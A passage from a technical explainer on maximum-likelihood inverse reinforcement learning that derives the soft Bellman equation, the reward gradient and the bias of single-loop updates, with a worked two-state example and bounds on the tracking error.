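# Single-loop and two-timescale maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning: convergence guarantees and the bias that remains

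## Inverse reinforcement learning as a problem with two levels

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. This works for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but less well for tasks such as cleaning a table or driving a taxi, which people can demonstrate far more easily than they can score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, and it has since been applied at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips.

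A program that copies an expert's behavior is only good for the world in which the expert acted, whereas an inferred reward can also be used to predict behavior in a changed world, such as the routes drivers would take if a bridge closed. Those predictions are only as good as the reward, so an algorithm that imitates the expert well but gets the reward wrong has failed at the main purpose of inferring one.

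### The expert's decision problem

The usual model of the expert is a Markov decision process with a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, a distribution $\eta$ for the first state, a reward $r(s,a;\theta)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In each period the expert sees the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward and moves to a new state $s'$. The model multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. IRL tries to find $\theta$, which may be a few weights on hand-picked features or all the weights of a neural network.

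A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that cares only about expected discounted reward almost always has a single best action in each state and takes it every time. This is a problem when fitting the model to data, because if two drivers at the same junction turn different ways, the model assigns probability zero to at least one of the turns.

Entropy regularization removes the difficulty by paying the agent a bonus for keeping its options open. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is

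$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s),$$

which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, if the agent chooses uniformly at random. The agent maximizes

$$J_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))+r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy term can be multiplied by a weight called the temperature. With a temperature near zero, the agent almost always chooses the best action, and with a very large one it chooses almost at random. The effects of the temperature and the overall scale of the reward cannot be distinguished from behaviour alone, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the common convention of setting the temperature to one.

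Two functions keep the accounts. The soft value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward plus entropy that policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onward. The soft Q-function

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a;\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

is the expected discounted reward plus future policy entropy after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

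To find the best policy, look at one state and suppose the Q-values are already there. The agent picks probabilities $q(a)$ to maximize $\sum_a q(a)Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log q(a) = Q(s,a) + \text{constant}$, so each probability is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, and the maximum works out to $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. Writing $Q_\theta$, $V_\theta$ and $\pi_\theta$ for the optimal quantities under reward $\theta$, this gives

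$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_\theta(s')],\qquad V_\theta(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q_\theta(s,a),$$

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)\big).$$

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A state's value is a smoothed maximum over its actions' Q-values, which is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. The second line is the softmax form of the optimal policy. Raising an action's Q-value by 1 multiplies its probability relative to any other action by $e \approx 2.7$. If a state has two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent, and the state's value is 1.31.

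*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example that helps show what the smoothed maximum does. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first fork, one branch is a single route and the other later splits in two. A softmax over ordinary Q-values, which ignore the entropy of later choices, weights the two branches equally, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 percent of the traffic. Without discounting, the soft value of the branch that splits is higher by $\log 2$, so that branch gets two thirds of the traffic and each route gets one third.

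The soft Bellman equation defines $Q_\theta$ in terms of itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that applying the right-hand side to any two guesses reduces the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated application (soft value iteration) converges to it. After $k$ rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the starting error. Soft policy iteration takes bigger steps, each of which computes the soft Q-function of the current policy and then makes the new policy proportional to the exponential of that function.

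### The likelihood and its two levels

Maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) picks the reward whose optimal policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write it as

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi J_\theta(\pi),$$

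where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\tau$ a trajectory of states and actions. The transition probabilities also affect how likely a trajectory is, but they do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out.

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning is a bilevel problem: its objective depends on the solution of another optimization problem. The outer level adjusts the reward parameters $\theta$ to fit the data, and the inner level turns each candidate reward into a policy. Computing the likelihood at $\theta$ requires solving the inner problem, because changing the reward for one stretch of road changes the value of every road that leads to it, and therefore the predicted behaviour of drivers who are still miles away.

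Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, rewrite the likelihood in a more revealing way. Replace $\log\pi_\theta$ by $Q_\theta - V_\theta$ and expand $Q_\theta$ with the soft Bellman equation. The value of each later state then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the value of the first state:

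$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\eta}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

Under a good reward, the expert scores well compared with the best that any policy could do. Adding a constant to the reward everywhere raises the expert's score and the best possible score equally, so it doesn't make the reward any better. The gradient also compares the expert's trajectories with those of the optimal policy $\pi_\theta$, so computing it requires that policy too.

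In practice the expert is a finite set of trajectories $\mathcal{D}$. Zeng and colleagues average the first term over $\mathcal{D}$ and leave the second alone, on the assumption that the learner knows the environment or can simulate it. If rewards lie between 0 and $C_r$, then for any fixed $\theta$ this surrogate differs from $L(\theta)$ by at most

$$\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

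with probability $1-\delta$. The bound is loose for small datasets. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 and 100 trajectories, it comes to about 14 at 95 percent confidence, on a scale where total discounted reward runs from 0 to 100.

### The nested loop and what it costs

The obvious algorithm handles the two levels with a nested loop. It fixes a reward, solves the policy problem to near-optimality, takes one step on the reward, and solves the policy problem again. Researchers in econometrics and machine learning developed this method independently.

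John Rust introduced this two-level structure in 1987, in work on when to replace bus engines. His model is of a kind economists call dynamic discrete choice, in which a person repeatedly picks from a short list of actions, each choice affects later ones, and the analyst tries to infer the preferences behind the choices. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm maximizes the likelihood in an outer loop, and for every trial value of the parameters, an inner loop computes the fixed point of the soft Bellman equation.

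Ziebart and colleagues developed the machine-learning version using GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states and assumed that the probability of a path grows exponentially with its reward. Each gradient step requires a backward pass through the network to compute action probabilities from the current reward, and a forward pass to compute how often the resulting policy visits each road segment. They fitted the model over a restricted class of reasonably good paths because this was much faster than considering all of them. The model's most likely route matched the driver's actual route over 79 percent of the distance on average, compared with 72 percent for predicting the fastest route.

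When any state can follow any other, Rawat and Rust count on the order of $|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|^2$ operations for one sweep of soft value iteration. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the contraction bound gives about 1,375 sweeps to cut the error by a factor of a million, and the nested loop has to compute a new solution at each reward step. Policy iteration needs only a few rounds, but each round takes on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|^3$ operations. For continuous states, the number of states itself becomes unmanageable. A grid with ten points in each of ten dimensions has ten billion states. A robot's joint angles and velocities easily make up ten dimensions, and at that point the inner loop becomes a full reinforcement-learning run.

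Economists looked for ways around this. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid solving the decision problem again for each trial reward by estimating choice probabilities directly from the data, though the method works poorly when there is little data relative to the number of states. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira swapped the two loops, fitting the reward fully after each policy update. If their procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as Rust's algorithm applied to the likelihood of the choices, but convergence is not guaranteed. Single-loop algorithms face a version of the same problem.

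### Taste shocks and entropy give the same model

In Rust's model, an agent who takes action $a$ in state $s$ receives $r(s,a;\theta)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a taste shock that the agent sees and the analyst does not. For instance, a depot manager may hear that an engine sounds rough, while the analyst has only the maintenance records. The agent places no value on randomness and always takes the best action. The choices look random only to the analyst, who does not see the shocks.

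The two models coincide when the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution, $\Pr(\varepsilon\le x)=\exp(-c\,e^{-x})$, with the constant $c$ set so that the mean is zero. The proof rests on the fact that the maximum of several shifted Gumbel variables is again a shifted Gumbel variable:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)]\le x\Big)=\prod_a \exp\big(-c\,e^{-x}e^{Q(s,a)}\big)=\exp\Big(-c\,e^{-x}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

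This is the original distribution shifted by $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$. The expected value of the best option is therefore exactly the soft value, and a similar integral shows that action $a$ is best with the softmax probability. The two formulations thus have the same recursion, fixed point and policy.

Kang also explains where the entropy comes from. When the agent chooses action $a$, the expected shock for that action is $-\log\pi(a|s)$, since the agent chooses an unattractive action only when its shock is large. Averaging this over actions gives the entropy of the policy. IRL models this entropy as a bonus for randomness, but in the economic model it is the average benefit of acting on information that the analyst lacks.

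Data on states and actions cannot distinguish the two interpretations. Rawat and Rust prefer the economic one because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour, but they concede that economists chose these shocks largely for computational convenience. Normally distributed shocks give no closed formula, and shocks that persist from one period to the next invalidate the derivation. When its assumptions hold, though, the equivalence means that a convergence theorem for ML-IRL also applies to estimating dynamic discrete choice models.

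### Linear rewards and the shape of the likelihood

Suppose the reward is linear, $r(s,a;\theta)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. Maximum-entropy IRL starts by considering all policies whose expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's, and seeks the one with the greatest discounted entropy, $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)]$. The reward does not appear in this problem.

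The reward comes from the constraints. Each feature has a Lagrange multiplier that weights the gap between the policy's total for that feature and the expert's, and $\theta$ is the vector of these multipliers. For fixed $\theta$, the best policy solves the inner problem of ML-IRL with reward $\theta^\top\phi$. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian gives $\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)]$ minus the expert's expected discounted reward, which is $-L(\theta)$. The dual problem is to minimize this over $\theta$, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood.

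Zeng and colleagues proved in 2022 that, with linear rewards, ML-IRL is the Lagrangian dual of maximum-entropy IRL, and that the highest log-likelihood equals minus the highest entropy. The 2022 paper omits the minus sign, which cannot be right in general because log-probabilities are never positive and these entropies are never negative. The 2024 paper extends the result to the surrogate built from a finite dataset.

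The theorem uses a 2010 definition of entropy by Ziebart and co-authors, which counts only the randomness of the policy. Ziebart's original version, in the 2008 taxi paper, measured the entropy of whole paths, which includes randomness in the environment and, as Rawat and Rust explain, biases the model towards risky actions. The two versions agree on a road network with deterministic transitions.

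The likelihood is therefore concave, which can also be shown directly. For any fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is a linear function of $\theta$ plus a constant. The optimal value $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the maximum of many such functions, so it is convex. The likelihood is the expert's term, which is linear, minus this convex value, so it is concave. Every stationary point, a parameter at which the true likelihood gradient is zero, is then a global optimum, and an algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

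A reward that globally maximizes the likelihood may still differ from the expert's reward. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. Zeng and colleagues obtain a unique solution in the linear case by assuming that the analyst knows the reward of one reference action in every state.

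Most of this no longer holds when the reward is a neural network. Expected reward under a fixed policy is no longer linear in $\theta$, so the argument for concavity fails at its first step, and the likelihood may have several peaks as well as saddle points. An algorithm may therefore converge to a poor stationary point. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that very wide networks avoid this problem because they behave almost linearly. Concavity can also fail because of the form of the likelihood. They point out that the undiscounted likelihood for one group of Rust's bus data can be non-concave. The value terms cancel only with the discount weights and exact transition probabilities, and without them some convex terms remain with a positive sign.

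For nonlinear rewards, the general theory guarantees at most a stationary point, even if the algorithm solves the inner problem exactly. Many algorithms only solve it approximately. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method for robot control, ran only a few policy iterations per reward update to save time. The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues makes a single policy update before each reward update. Each gradient therefore comes from a policy that is not optimal for the current reward, and the reward changes again before the policy can become optimal. This raises the question of when such an algorithm still finds the correct reward.

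## Deriving the reward gradient and its bias

A single-loop ML-IRL algorithm updates the reward with a gradient computed from a policy it has not finished optimizing. To bound the error in this gradient, we first need the exact gradient.

### The exact gradient

The derivation starts from the form of the likelihood in which the values of all later states have cancelled, leaving the expert's expected reward minus the optimal soft value of the first state:

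$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\eta}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The expert's term is easy to differentiate, since only the reward in it depends on $\theta$. For the other term, differentiate $V_\theta(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_\theta(s,a)$. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average with softmax weights, and those weights are the optimal policy:

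$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla Q_\theta(s,a),\qquad \nabla Q_\theta(s,a)=\nabla r(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nabla V_\theta(s')\big].$$

Together these form an ordinary Bellman equation for the policy $\pi_\theta$, with $\nabla r$ as the reward and no entropy term. Substituting the equation into itself $n$ times gives the first $n$ discounted reward gradients plus a remainder of $\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla V_\theta(s_n)]$. The remainder vanishes as $n$ grows if $\nabla r$ is bounded. Therefore

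$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big].$$

Zeng and colleagues prove this formula in their 2022 paper. In the appendix, the last line for $\nabla Q_\theta$ is missing a factor $\gamma^t$, but the final gradient has it.

With a linear reward, $\nabla r$ is the feature vector $\phi$, so the gradient is the difference between the expert's discounted feature totals and the policy's. With a neural network, backpropagation computes $\nabla r$ at each state and action along a trajectory. In both cases the learner must run the policy and differentiate the reward, but it never differentiates the policy or the environment.

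### Why the policy's derivative drops out

The policy's derivative does not appear, even though $\pi_\theta$ changes with $\theta$, because of the envelope theorem. For an agent that starts in $s_0$, the optimal value is $V_\theta(s_0)=\max_\pi J_\theta(\pi)$. A change in $\theta$ affects this value directly, through the rewards, and indirectly, through the agent's response. At a maximum, small changes of policy have no first-order effect on the objective, so the indirect effect is zero to first order.

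The cancellation is easy to see in a single state. Write the value as $V=\sum_a\pi(a)\big(Q(a)-\log\pi(a)\big)$ and differentiate everything, including the policy. The extra terms are

$$\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)\big(Q(a)-\log\pi(a)-1\big)=(V-1)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)=0.$$

The first equality holds because $Q(a)-\log\pi(a)$ equals $V$ for every action under the optimal policy, and the second because probabilities sum to one. Under a suboptimal policy, $Q(a)-\log\pi(a)$ differs between actions, so the first equality fails.

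### A two-state example

Suppose an agent in state 0 can choose "stay", which keeps it there, or "go", which takes it to state 1. Both choices give zero reward. State 1 has a single action, which gives reward $\theta$ and returns the agent to state 0. The agent starts in state 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the expert's true $\theta$ is 1.

Let $p$ be the probability of "go", and let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the expected discounted numbers of visits to the two states. Every period is spent in one state or the other, so $n_0+n_1=1/(1-\gamma)=10$. Each visit to state 1 follows a "go" one period earlier, so $n_1=\gamma p\,n_0$. Hence

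$$n_1=\frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma p)}.$$

The reward gradient $\nabla r$ is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, so the likelihood gradient is the expert's $n_1$ minus the $n_1$ of the optimal policy for the current $\theta$.

To find the optimal policy, let $\Delta=Q_\theta(0,\text{go})-Q_\theta(0,\text{stay})$, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The soft Bellman equation gives $Q_\theta(0,\text{stay})=\gamma V_\theta(0)$ and $Q_\theta(0,\text{go})=\gamma\big(\theta+\gamma V_\theta(0)\big)$. It also gives $V_\theta(0)=\gamma V_\theta(0)+\log(1+e^\Delta)$. Eliminating $V_\theta(0)$ leaves one equation in one unknown:

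$$\Delta=\gamma\big(\theta-\log(1+e^{\Delta})\big).$$

At $\theta=1$ the solution is $\Delta\approx0.188$, so the expert chooses "go" with probability 0.547 and makes $0.4921/0.14921\approx3.298$ discounted visits to state 1. At $\theta=0$ the solution is $\Delta\approx-0.4455$, which gives $p\approx0.390$ and $0.3514/0.13514\approx2.600$ visits. The true gradient at $\theta=0$ is therefore $3.298-2.600=0.698$, which is positive because the true $\theta$ is larger.

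Even when the reward is zero everywhere, the agent prefers "stay" to "go", because state 1 offers no choice and the agent loses a period of entropy by going there.

The values are consistent with the formula. $V_\theta(0)$ rises from 4.950 at $\theta=0$ to 7.914 at $\theta=1$, an average slope of 2.96. This lies between the slopes that the formula gives at the two ends, which are the visit counts 2.600 and 3.298.

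### Bilevel problems without this shortcut

The policy's derivative drops out because the outer objective depends on the policy only through $V_\theta(s_0)$, which is the quantity the inner problem maximizes. In general bilevel reinforcement learning, the outer objective can be any function $f(\theta,\omega)$ of the reward parameters and the policy parameters $\omega$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}f(\theta,\omega^*(\theta))=\nabla_\theta f+\Big(\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\omega f,\qquad \frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}J\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}J.$$

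Researchers call this total derivative the hypergradient. Reward learning from human preferences requires the second term if people compare trajectories from the policy that the reward produces, because changing the reward then changes which trajectories they compare. But the term contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that has $10^{12}$ entries for a policy with a million parameters.

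Penalty methods avoid the Hessian by adding a penalty to the outer objective when the policy falls short of optimal. They need only first derivatives, but their gradient is approximate. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) describe an earlier penalty algorithm with a tuning parameter $\sigma$ and batches of $B$ samples. Its approximation error is of order $\sigma^2$ and its sampling error is of order $1/(\sigma^2B)$, so lowering $\sigma$ reduces the first but raises the second unless $B$ grows. Up to logarithmic factors, that algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, while their own method needs $\epsilon^{-2}$.

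Their method uses the softmax form of the optimal policy, which at temperature 1 gives $\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla Q_\theta-\nabla V_\theta$. They estimate both gradients with a variant of Q-learning that treats $\nabla r$ as the reward, which avoids the Hessian. However, the learner must maintain a value function with one component per reward parameter. If the policy network cannot represent the softmax policy exactly, some error also remains in the gradient.

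The ML-IRL gradient is the expert's average of $\sum_t\gamma^t(\nabla Q_\theta-\nabla V_\theta)$. It is special because the same identity cancels the value gradients at later states, leaving $\nabla V_\theta(s_0)$ as the only value gradient. The learner can estimate this term by running the policy from $s_0$.

The hypergradient sometimes doesn't exist. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, consider policies that must also satisfy constraints, such as a safety budget. Several policies may be optimal for the same reward, and a tiny change in the reward can change the optimal policy abruptly. They therefore redefine the outer objective as the expected loss of the policy that a fixed, randomized training algorithm returns.

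To differentiate this new objective, they randomize the rewards that the training algorithm receives. If a reward $a$ lies between $-A$ and $A$, the algorithm receives $2A$ with probability $\tfrac12+a/(4A)$ and $-2A$ otherwise. With $A=1$ and $a=0.5$, it receives 2 with probability 0.625 and $-2$ with probability 0.375, so the average is 0.5. The reward parameters influence training only through these known probabilities, so a standard identity for differentiating probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the new objective's gradient without differentiating through any policy update.

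This is a clever way around the problem of unfinished policies, but it seems poorly suited to IRL. The fitted reward would explain the expert only when combined with one particular training procedure, and it might predict badly when optimized fully in a different environment. The sample bound also grows quickly. With equal accuracy targets at both levels, it scales as $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 256. ML-IRL has less need for this approach because entropy regularization makes the optimal policy unique and, for smooth rewards, makes it change smoothly with $\theta$.

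### Substituting an unfinished policy

At reward step $k$, the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues has a reward parameter $\theta_k$ and a policy $\pi_k$. One soft policy iteration gives the new policy $\pi_{k+1}\propto\exp Q_k$, where $Q_k$ is the soft Q-function of $\pi_k$ under the current reward. The algorithm then samples one expert trajectory $\tau^E$ and one trajectory $\tau^A$ from $\pi_{k+1}$, and forms the estimate

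$$g_k=h(\theta_k;\tau^E)-h(\theta_k;\tau^A),\qquad h(\theta;\tau)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla r(s_t,a_t;\theta).$$

The gradient bias is the expected estimate, given the current reward and policy, minus the true gradient:

$$b_k=\mathbb{E}[g_k]-\nabla L(\theta_k)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta_k}}\big[h(\theta_k;\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[h(\theta_k;\tau)\big].$$

The expert's term appears in both gradients and cancels. It also cancels with a finite dataset if we measure the bias against the gradient of the surrogate likelihood built from that dataset. Using one pair of trajectories to estimate the gradient also adds noise, but unlike the bias, this noise averages to zero over repeated samples.

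In the earlier example at $\theta=0$, if the current policy were uniform ($p=0.5$) and the learner used it directly, it would count $0.45/0.145\approx3.103$ visits and estimate the gradient as 0.195.

Now let it make one soft policy iteration first. Under the uniform policy, the value of state 0 includes an entropy of $\log2$ in the current period, and the value of state 1 is $v_1=0.9\,v_0$:

$$v_0=\log2+0.9\big(\tfrac12v_0+\tfrac12v_1\big)=0.693+0.855\,v_0,$$

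so $v_0\approx4.780$ and $v_1\approx4.302$. The Q-values in state 0 are $0.9\,v_0\approx4.302$ for "stay" and $0.9\,v_1\approx3.872$ for "go". Their difference of $-0.430$ gives $p\approx0.394$, which means 2.618 visits and a gradient of 0.680.

| Policy at $\theta=0$ | Probability of "go" | Discounted visits to state 1 | Gradient | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.390 | 2.600 | 0.698 | 0 |
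| Uniform | 0.500 | 3.103 | 0.195 | −0.503 |
| One soft policy iteration from uniform | 0.394 | 2.618 | 0.680 | −0.018 |

The uniform policy's value in state 0 is only 3.4 percent below the optimum, but the policy visits state 1 about 19 percent too often, and the resulting gradient is 72 percent too small. The envelope argument explains part of this. Near the optimum, a policy error of size $\delta$ lowers the value by order $\delta^2$ but can change the visit counts by order $\delta$. The gradient is also a fairly small difference between two larger numbers, which magnifies the relative error. A plateau in the agent's return is therefore weak evidence that the gradient is accurate.

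The bias matters most near the solution, where the true gradient is close to zero. At $\theta=1$ the true gradient is zero, but the uniform policy gives an estimate of 0.195. If the learner never updated that policy, it would keep raising $\theta$ forever. One soft policy iteration from the uniform policy at $\theta=1$ changes the estimate to about $-0.003$.

### Bounding the bias

The bound uses the discounted visitation distribution of a policy, $d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)$, which is the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each state–action pair. Since $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\nabla r(s,a;\theta)$, the bias depends only on how the two policies' distributions differ. If no reward gradient is longer than $L_r$, then

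$$\|b_k\|\le\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big|d_{\pi_{\theta_k}}(s,a)-d_{\pi_{k+1}}(s,a)\big|=2L_q\,\big\|d_{\pi_{\theta_k}}-d_{\pi_{k+1}}\big\|_{TV},\qquad L_q=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

The total variation distance $\|\cdot\|_{TV}$ is half the sum of absolute differences, which is where the 2 comes from.

Both policies are softmax functions of a table of Q-values: $\pi_{\theta_k}$ comes from $Q_{\theta_k}$, and $\pi_{k+1}$ from $Q_k$. Suppose that changing the table by a Euclidean distance $x$ moves the visitation distribution by at most $C_d\,x$. The table has $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ entries, so its Euclidean length is at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}$ times its largest entry. Combining these steps gives

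$$\|b_k\|\le2L_qC_d\big\|Q_{\theta_k}-Q_k\big\|_2\le2L_qC_d\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}\;\big\|Q_{\theta_k}-Q_k\big\|_\infty.$$

The last factor is the tracking error, the largest gap between the soft Q-function of the current policy and that of the optimal policy for the current reward. It is defined using $\pi_k$, the policy before the update, because $Q_k$ determines $\pi_{k+1}$. If the learner has only an estimate of $Q_k$, the evaluation error adds to the tracking error, as Zeng and colleagues show in the 2024 version of the proof.

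For a linear reward, $L_r$ is the length of the longest feature vector. For a neural network, the assumption that $L_r$ is finite generally requires some limit on the weights. $L_q$ adds up the effect of a reward change over the whole discounted future, so at $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 times $L_r$. It also bounds how fast the optimal Q-values can change with $\theta$.

$C_d$ measures how strongly a change in the policy's parameters shifts the places the agent visits. Zeng and colleagues take it from Xu, Wang and Liang (2020), in *Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, who give the formula

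$$C_d=\tfrac12\,C_\pi\Big(1+\big\lceil\log_\rho\kappa^{-1}\big\rceil+\frac{1}{1-\rho}\Big).$$

Here $C_\pi$ bounds how fast the action probabilities change with the parameters. The constants $\kappa$ and $\rho$ come from an assumption that, after $t$ steps, the distribution of the agent's state is within $\kappa\rho^t$ of a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting state. If $\rho$ is close to 1, the starting state can matter for a long time, a small change in behaviour can have lasting effects on which states the agent visits, and $C_d$ is large.

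The square root is the most worrying part because it grows with the size of the problem, reaching about 950 for a road network with 300,000 states and three actions in each. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their constants depend on the number of states and actions, and expect an analysis with function approximation to reduce this dependence.

For discounted problems, though, a more direct argument removes the square root altogether. If no Q-value differs by more than $x$, the softmax probabilities in any state differ by at most $x/2$ in total variation. Two agents that start together and follow the two policies can then be matched so that they part ways with probability at most $x/2$ per step. By step $t$ they have separated with probability at most $(t+1)x/2$, and averaging over discounted time gives $x/(2(1-\gamma))$. Substituting this for the total variation distance above gives

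$$\|b_k\|\le\frac{L_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big\|Q_{\theta_k}-Q_k\big\|_\infty.$$

This version needs neither $C_d$ nor the assumption about forgetting, and it holds for any number of states.

Even so, the bound is very loose in the example. At $\theta=0$, the uniform policy's Q-values for "stay" and "go" are 4.302 and 3.872, while the optimal ones are 4.455 and 4.010. The tracking error is the largest gap, 0.153, which occurs both for "stay" and in state 1. With $L_r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on the bias is about 15. The actual bias after one soft policy iteration is 0.018, more than 800 times smaller. Even an agent that always chose "go" would make only 4.74 discounted visits to state 1, so no policy could produce a bias of 15.

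Much of the slack arises because the softmax ignores errors that all actions in a state share. The uniform policy undervalues "stay" by 0.153 and "go" by 0.137. The tracking error counts the full 0.153, but the choice between the two actions depends only on the difference between their values, which is off by 0.015.

The bound is therefore of little use for estimating the bias in a particular run. It matters because it shrinks in proportion to the tracking error, so any combination of policy updates and reward steps that drives the tracking error to zero also removes the gradient bias.

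## Choosing the policy update and carrying it over between reward steps

The gradient bias shrinks with the tracking error, so a single-loop algorithm has to keep the tracking error small while the reward is changing. How well it does this depends on how much work goes into each policy update and whether the update starts from the previous policy or from scratch.

### What counts as one policy update

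The convergence proof of Zeng and colleagues uses soft policy iteration, which makes the new policy proportional to the exponential of the soft Q-function. This update takes one pass over the Q-table. Computing the Q-function takes more computation because it requires a full policy evaluation, either by solving a linear system with one unknown per state or by sweeping over the states until the values converge. At $\gamma=0.9$, 132 sweeps guarantee a millionfold reduction in the evaluation error. The algorithm therefore has a single loop only if an exact evaluation counts as one operation.

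Soft value iteration takes much less computation. The learner stores a table of Q-values, applies the soft Bellman operator to it once, and uses the softmax of the table as its policy. This is soft policy iteration with only one evaluation sweep, because when a policy is the softmax of a table, the first evaluation sweep from that table gives the same result as the soft Bellman operator.

In large problems, neural networks replace the tables. An actor-critic algorithm trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to choose actions, taking a few gradient steps on each. In their robot experiments, Zeng and colleagues use several steps of one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, but their convergence theorem covers only the exact update.

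Natural policy gradient methods come closer to a theory of partial updates. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, study an update that, at temperature 1, has the form

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)^{1-c}\,\exp\big(c\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big),\qquad 0<c\le1.$$

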